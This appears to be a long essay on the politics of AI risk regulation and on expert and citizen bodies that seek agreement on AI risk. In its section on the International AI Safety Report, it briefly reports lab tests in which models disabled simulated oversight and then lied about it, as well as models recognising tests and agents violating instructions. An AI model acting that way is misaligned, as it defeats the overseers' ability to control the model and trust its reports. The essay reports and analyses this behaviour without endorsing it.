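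Trump opposed regulation throughout the autumn, though his tone varied. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The last two remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he meant measures that companies build for themselves, as in the accord.

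In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's legislative plan would override many of those laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed the plan as a proposal in July 2026.

Other governments mostly issued declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call with ten companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

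Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill. The proposal may therefore delay binding law in Britain.

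### Who would slow down first

On the day Coxon resigned, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Truman had accepted the same argument for developing the hydrogen bomb. Bessent added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

China's government did not welcome the appeals either. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo was responding to an essay in which Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked the United States to keep its export controls on China. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a plan for the United States to slow down and stay ahead, so Guo's reply does not show that China would refuse to slow down if the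 United States did too.

Bessent's argument is strongest against slowing down alone. It is weaker against an agreement that binds both the United States and China, provided each could check what the other was doing. Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions without an agreement. If it led by nine months and the precautions delayed it by six, it would still be three months ahead. Nobody knows the real figures, and a lead is hard to measure when companies keep their best models private. The two governments have taken one small step, a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after a Chinese state visit in September.

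Sacks instead argued that the companies were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked and should stop pretending they needed permission. He is partly right, since any one of them could delay a model at any time, and Anthropic has done so. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to competitors that do not, and then have no influence over how those competitors behave. The companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei therefore says that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need the government's support.

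### The tobacco strategy in reverse

One explanation for the warnings is that they distract lawmakers. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk up an unproven harm, whereas cigarette makers manufactured doubt about a proven one. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Warnings about the end of civilisation made those problems look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it.

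Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter then paused. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, and he does not claim that they planned this in secret.

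This is a reasonable suspicion, but academics had worried about losing control of AI long before these companies had anything to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The European Union's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, also added duties for the makers of very powerful general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original draft. These makers must test for "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. If the companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it partly backfired.

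In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction theory on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to human survival became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured readers' worries, however, not how parliaments use their time. A parliament has limited time for AI, and a committee that spends it on superintelligence may never get to discrimination, even if its members still care about it.

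Warning that a product might overthrow humanity can also make it sound worth investing in. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a draft share prospectus that also set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The prospectus is weak evidence of anyone's beliefs, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect a company from later lawsuits. But it does show that the company thought it could both warn about AI and sell it.

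### Who would gain from the rules

The more common accusation in Washington is regulatory capture. Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan, and The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want rules that would "cement their market position and block new competitors". Philip Morris had supported the 2009 tobacco law for a similar reason.

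Sacks had made the argument in more detail in October, about a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that it would cover more companies over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $16 million today would cost $4 million in four years, and many more start-ups could afford one.

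But lawmakers can fix this without abandoning the bill, by raising the threshold over time or exempting small companies. California set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, and applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks himself said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

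Parts of Amodei's plan also count against the capture theory. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either provision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages with approval, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

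Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that each of the September proposals would help Anthropic, which was already doing the kind of testing it wanted the government to require of its competitors. Karpf especially doubts the proposal for embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there. If the AI industry's backers match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the companies they are supposed to check.

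He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Robert Kehoe's laboratory, which the makers of leaded petrol funded, would be another apt comparison. In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which addresses Karpf's complaint that voluntary monitoring is unenforceable. The proposal doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or whether they could later work for the companies. A law could resolve both questions by funding evaluators through an industry levy and requiring a waiting period before they take jobs at the companies.

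Neither version of the charge is much help in judging whether AI is dangerous. A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, as DuPont expected to when it backed limits on CFCs.

### When a warning counts as evidence

Someone who cannot judge the science may still want to know how far to trust a company that says its own technology is dangerous. That depends on how likely the company would be to say so if it were not. Let *D* stand for serious danger and *W* for a warning. Hearing the warning should multiply the odds of danger by

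P(*W* | *D*) / P(*W* | not *D*).

Suppose two people both put the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and both think a company would be 90 per cent likely to warn of a real danger. The first thinks the company would also be 60 per cent likely to warn of an imaginary one, because warnings attract investors. For that person, a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 (90 divided by 60), which raises the chance to only about 14 per cent. The second thinks companies seldom frighten their customers without reason, and puts the likelihood of a warning about an imaginary danger at 10 per cent. A warning then multiplies the odds by nine and raises the chance to 50 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they show how two people can reason correctly from the same warning and reach very different views.

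A warning is more convincing if the speaker gives something up to act on it, since people are less likely to make sacrifices for a claim they do not believe. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

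These acts required some sacrifice, but not much. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and the delay doesn't apply to other companies. Its 14-day wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, although a company that expects competitors to keep going has a reason to do less on its own. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's own share sale.

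Employees who criticise their employer risk more personally. Coxon left a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, stayed at the company but publicly agreed with Coxon. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, which was an awkward thing to say shortly before a share sale. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are less telling, because a junior employee risked little by signing alongside Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

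The number of signatures can also mislead, because people who work in the same few buildings, read the same papers and were hired partly for caring about AI safety may all be making the same mistake. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But Christiano wrote a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, so his agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be.

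Academics such as Bengio, who do not sell AI models, are better witnesses on this point. They have reputations to protect and research to fund, but no company's share price depends on what they say. But academics disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not sell models either, think the danger is manageable. Sceptics in industry also have interests of their own. LeCun, for example, left Meta to start a company built on a different approach to AI. An outsider who discounts everyone with a financial stake is left with the experts in the surveys, who are divided. Their division is a reason to take the warnings seriously but not to treat them as proof.

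### An industry divided over the law

AI companies disagree about regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported the bill, including some from companies that opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later.

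What a company says in public may also differ from what its lobbyists ask for. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that powerful AI should need a licence. The following month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In September 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Bores opposes the company, but his accusation is specific enough to check. In reply to a related criticism, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said the company did not yet have a formal policy for reporting serious incidents but was working on one.

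The largest sums went into elections. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state laws and supports candidates who favour light national rules. It began with more than $100 million in commitments, according to The Wall Street Journal, and later said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money and later signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf. The committee's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to spend tens of millions of dollars on state elections.

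In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. Leading the Future, on the opposing side, said it had raised more than six times as much. The side with more money has not always won. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Several large technology companies had wanted the ban, and Amodei had publicly opposed it.

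In October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI executives despite their campaigning, and had begun to see them as a political liability. A legislator who distrusts the executives and hears them contradict one another can easily put off a decision, even though most voters in the polls wanted independent safety standards.

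## Bodies and procedures meant to produce agreement on AI

Since 2023, governments, researchers and rival forecasters have tried several ways to find out what experts or the public can agree on about AI risk. Most have produced documents that many people could endorse, but few have led a government to act.

### Summarising evidence and forming a consensus

Bommasani distinguishes synthesizing evidence from forming a consensus. Synthesizing evidence means gathering existing studies and reporting what they show, including where experts already agree. Forming a consensus means getting experts to work through their disagreements until they reach a shared view or can state exactly where they differ. In 2025 Bommasani thought AI had one good synthesis, the International AI Safety Report, but no established way of forming a consensus.

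Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to provide one. More than 16,000 people attended it in 2024, and Bommasani thinks researchers and governments would both respect its conclusions. The paper proposes three inexpensive pilots:

- a working group that would meet all year and present its conclusions at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey scientists' views or analyse conflicting evidence
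- debates in the main programme, with surveys before and after the conference to measure agreement

Bommasani argues that disagreement among AI researchers doesn't rule out consensus, because climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC brought them together. People who rank the risks differently can still agree on better ways to measure them, or on how to reduce an uncertainty. For example, many experts accept that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much the release adds to existing risks, even though they dispute the amount.

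The comparison with climate science is limited because much of the dispute over AI concerns systems nobody has built, whereas climate scientists could measure the atmosphere they were arguing about. Bommasani also acknowledges a criticism of the IPCC, that seeking consensus leads it to favour expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a similar process for AI might be least informative about catastrophic risks.

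It could do better on narrower questions. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, and a consensus on which tests qualify would be useful immediately. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* makes a related point about a treaty under which an expert council would decide when to relax limits on AI. If the council had to forecast the chance of extinction, a government might reject the forecast because that government was more willing to take risks or cared more about unemployment. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific technical problems the governments had chosen in advance.

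The conference's dependence on industry money would be a problem even for narrow questions. Bommasani would handle it much as NeurIPS handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers, but a whole conference cannot step aside the way a reviewer can by handing a paper to someone else. The plan is still a proposal, so governments have had nothing to act on.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit in Britain. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Yoshua Bengio chairs a team of more than 30 writers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on a draft. The nominating countries named in the report include China but not the United States. Outside researchers, civil society groups and companies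 such as OpenAI and Anthropic also reviewed drafts.

The writers decide which comments to accept, and governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. As a result, no government can delete an awkward finding, but none has committed itself to the findings.

The report describes disagreements as they come up rather than in a separate chapter, and it includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. Two prominent critics of the arguments for catastrophic AI risk took part, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser, but readers cannot tell which passages they would dispute.

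According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system could cause a severe loss of control only if it had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Laboratory tests had already produced evidence of the relevant abilities. Some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising tests, which makes test results less reliable.

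The writers still concluded that current systems could not cause a severe loss of control, partly because these systems could not reliably carry out long plans. They reported that experts disagreed about how likely this was to happen in future. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts also disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough to cause a loss of control.

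The report's reassurance about current systems has become outdated faster than its account of the dispute, because agents improved quickly during 2026. Any yearly report on AI has this weakness.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can welcome it without acting on it. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but it is hard to trace a particular law to either edition. Bengio influenced regulation more directly as chair of one of the groups that drafted the European Union's 2025 code of practice for developers of powerful models.

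### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the UN secretary-general recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel must publish a yearly summary of the evidence without recommending policies. It may not cover military AI, just as the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons off their agenda.

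In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel, two of whom are American. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

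The panel took about three months to write its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026. The members warned that AI's abilities are outpacing methods of managing risk and that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and they found growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate instructions. They also listed questions they could not answer with confidence, including how much AI increases the risk that a private group will deliberately cause a pandemic.

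The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" that does not commit any of them to every point. In February, the British delegate had asked them to agree on and publish rules for handling differences of opinion. The report's account of their work covers their meetings but not how they settled disagreements.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that the panel has not shown it is independent of industry or governments. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. This promise addresses direct pressure, but not the subtler influence of an employer, a research grant or shares in an AI company.

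The report informed a meeting of the UN's 193 member states in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Governments have therefore discussed the panel's work, but that doesn't mean they will act on it. American opposition matters a great deal because, by the panel's figures, about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States.

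### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from China and the West have also met outside the UN, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in England in October 2023. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

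No government has turned the list into law. The line on self-improvement has also become harder to define. The UN panel cites a report that developers now use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, and it is unclear how much human involvement should count as approval and help.

Singapore's government brought scientists together in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. They published the Singapore Consensus on 8 May (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026), grouping the priorities under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Casper and Mindermann coordinated an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added a fourth group, on making society more resilient. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed as individuals.

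The contributors argue that competitors can lose little by sharing some safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do. They want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They also want hardware that would let a company or country prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. America and China could then check on each other, which would help answer the argument that America cannot slow down because China will not.

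Casper and Mindermann excluded policy research, so the contributors could agree that AI needs clear risk thresholds without deciding who should stop a company that crosses one. The contributors also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More research cannot provide those incentives. The contributors hope to influence research funding, but there is little sign that any government has changed its budget because of their list.

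Agreement between these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people are involved. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, and has taken part in the dialogues and the Singapore Consensus. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its claims, and the Singapore contributors drew on it for their priorities. On Miller's account of consensus, agreement among three groups with separate members and sources would deserve more trust.

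### A joint text by opponents

The essay that the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* writers published together avoids this problem, because its contributors had publicly disagreed. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreed on more than the disclosure rules and audits described earlier. Each side also conceded something to the other:

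| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| Conceded by the *AI 2027* writers | Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology |
| Conceded by the *AI as Normal Technology* writers | Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon |
| Accepted by both | Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend |
| Accepted by both | Governments should be able to track AI development and notice if a company secretly uses AI to improve itself rapidly |
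| Still disputed | Whether AI will soon improve itself fast enough to overcome the obstacles the sceptics expect |

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the last point the biggest disagreement. The project's forecasters expected rapid self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years. Amodei says AI was already speeding up its own development by mid-2026, but that does not show whether this will go as far as the forecasters expect.

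California enacted SB 53, which contains several of the measures both sides wanted, before the essay appeared in November 2025, so the essay cannot have caused the law. A different group of experts helped shape it. After vetoing the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a small group led by three academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state. Bommasani was one of the lead writers of their report. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protections, reporting of serious incidents and outside assessment of models. The legislature adopted versions of the first three but did not require outside audits.

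This effort has the clearest link to a law of any expert effort described here. The governor who had asked for the advice could sign a bill based on it without the group first having to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

### What citizens conclude when they have time

Ordinary polls record what people think before they have studied a subject. In a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, the organisers choose people who roughly reflect the population, give them balanced information and access to experts, and ask for their views after discussion.

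In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered the same questions before and after discussing AI chatbots in small groups. Opinion moved only modestly. Among Americans, the share who thought AI had a positive effect rose from about half to slightly more than half. Most participants in each country accepted chatbots that behaved like people, as long as users knew they were dealing with a machine. Meta paid for the poll and chose its subject, so the results are weak evidence of what people would conclude about the dangers of frontier AI.

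In 2019, two British citizens' juries with 36 members in total spent five days weighing the accuracy of AI systems against their ability to explain their decisions. The juries favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations equal or greater weight for hiring and criminal justice. Britain's data-protection regulator used these findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

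A panel's advice can come too late to be useful. In early 2024, Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to advise on European AI policy, but negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

Taiwan has the clearest case of a deliberation followed by a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 of the people who volunteered. They met online in groups of about ten to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants strongly supported making platforms verify who paid for advertisements and holding platforms liable for losses if they failed to act. In July the legislature passed a fraud law that imposed similar duties. Online fraud was already very unpopular, so the assembly may have done more to speed up the law and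 shape its details than to change people's opinions.

None of these exercises asked people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept in return for faster progress. Experts have no special authority on that question, and an assembly could consider it without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.
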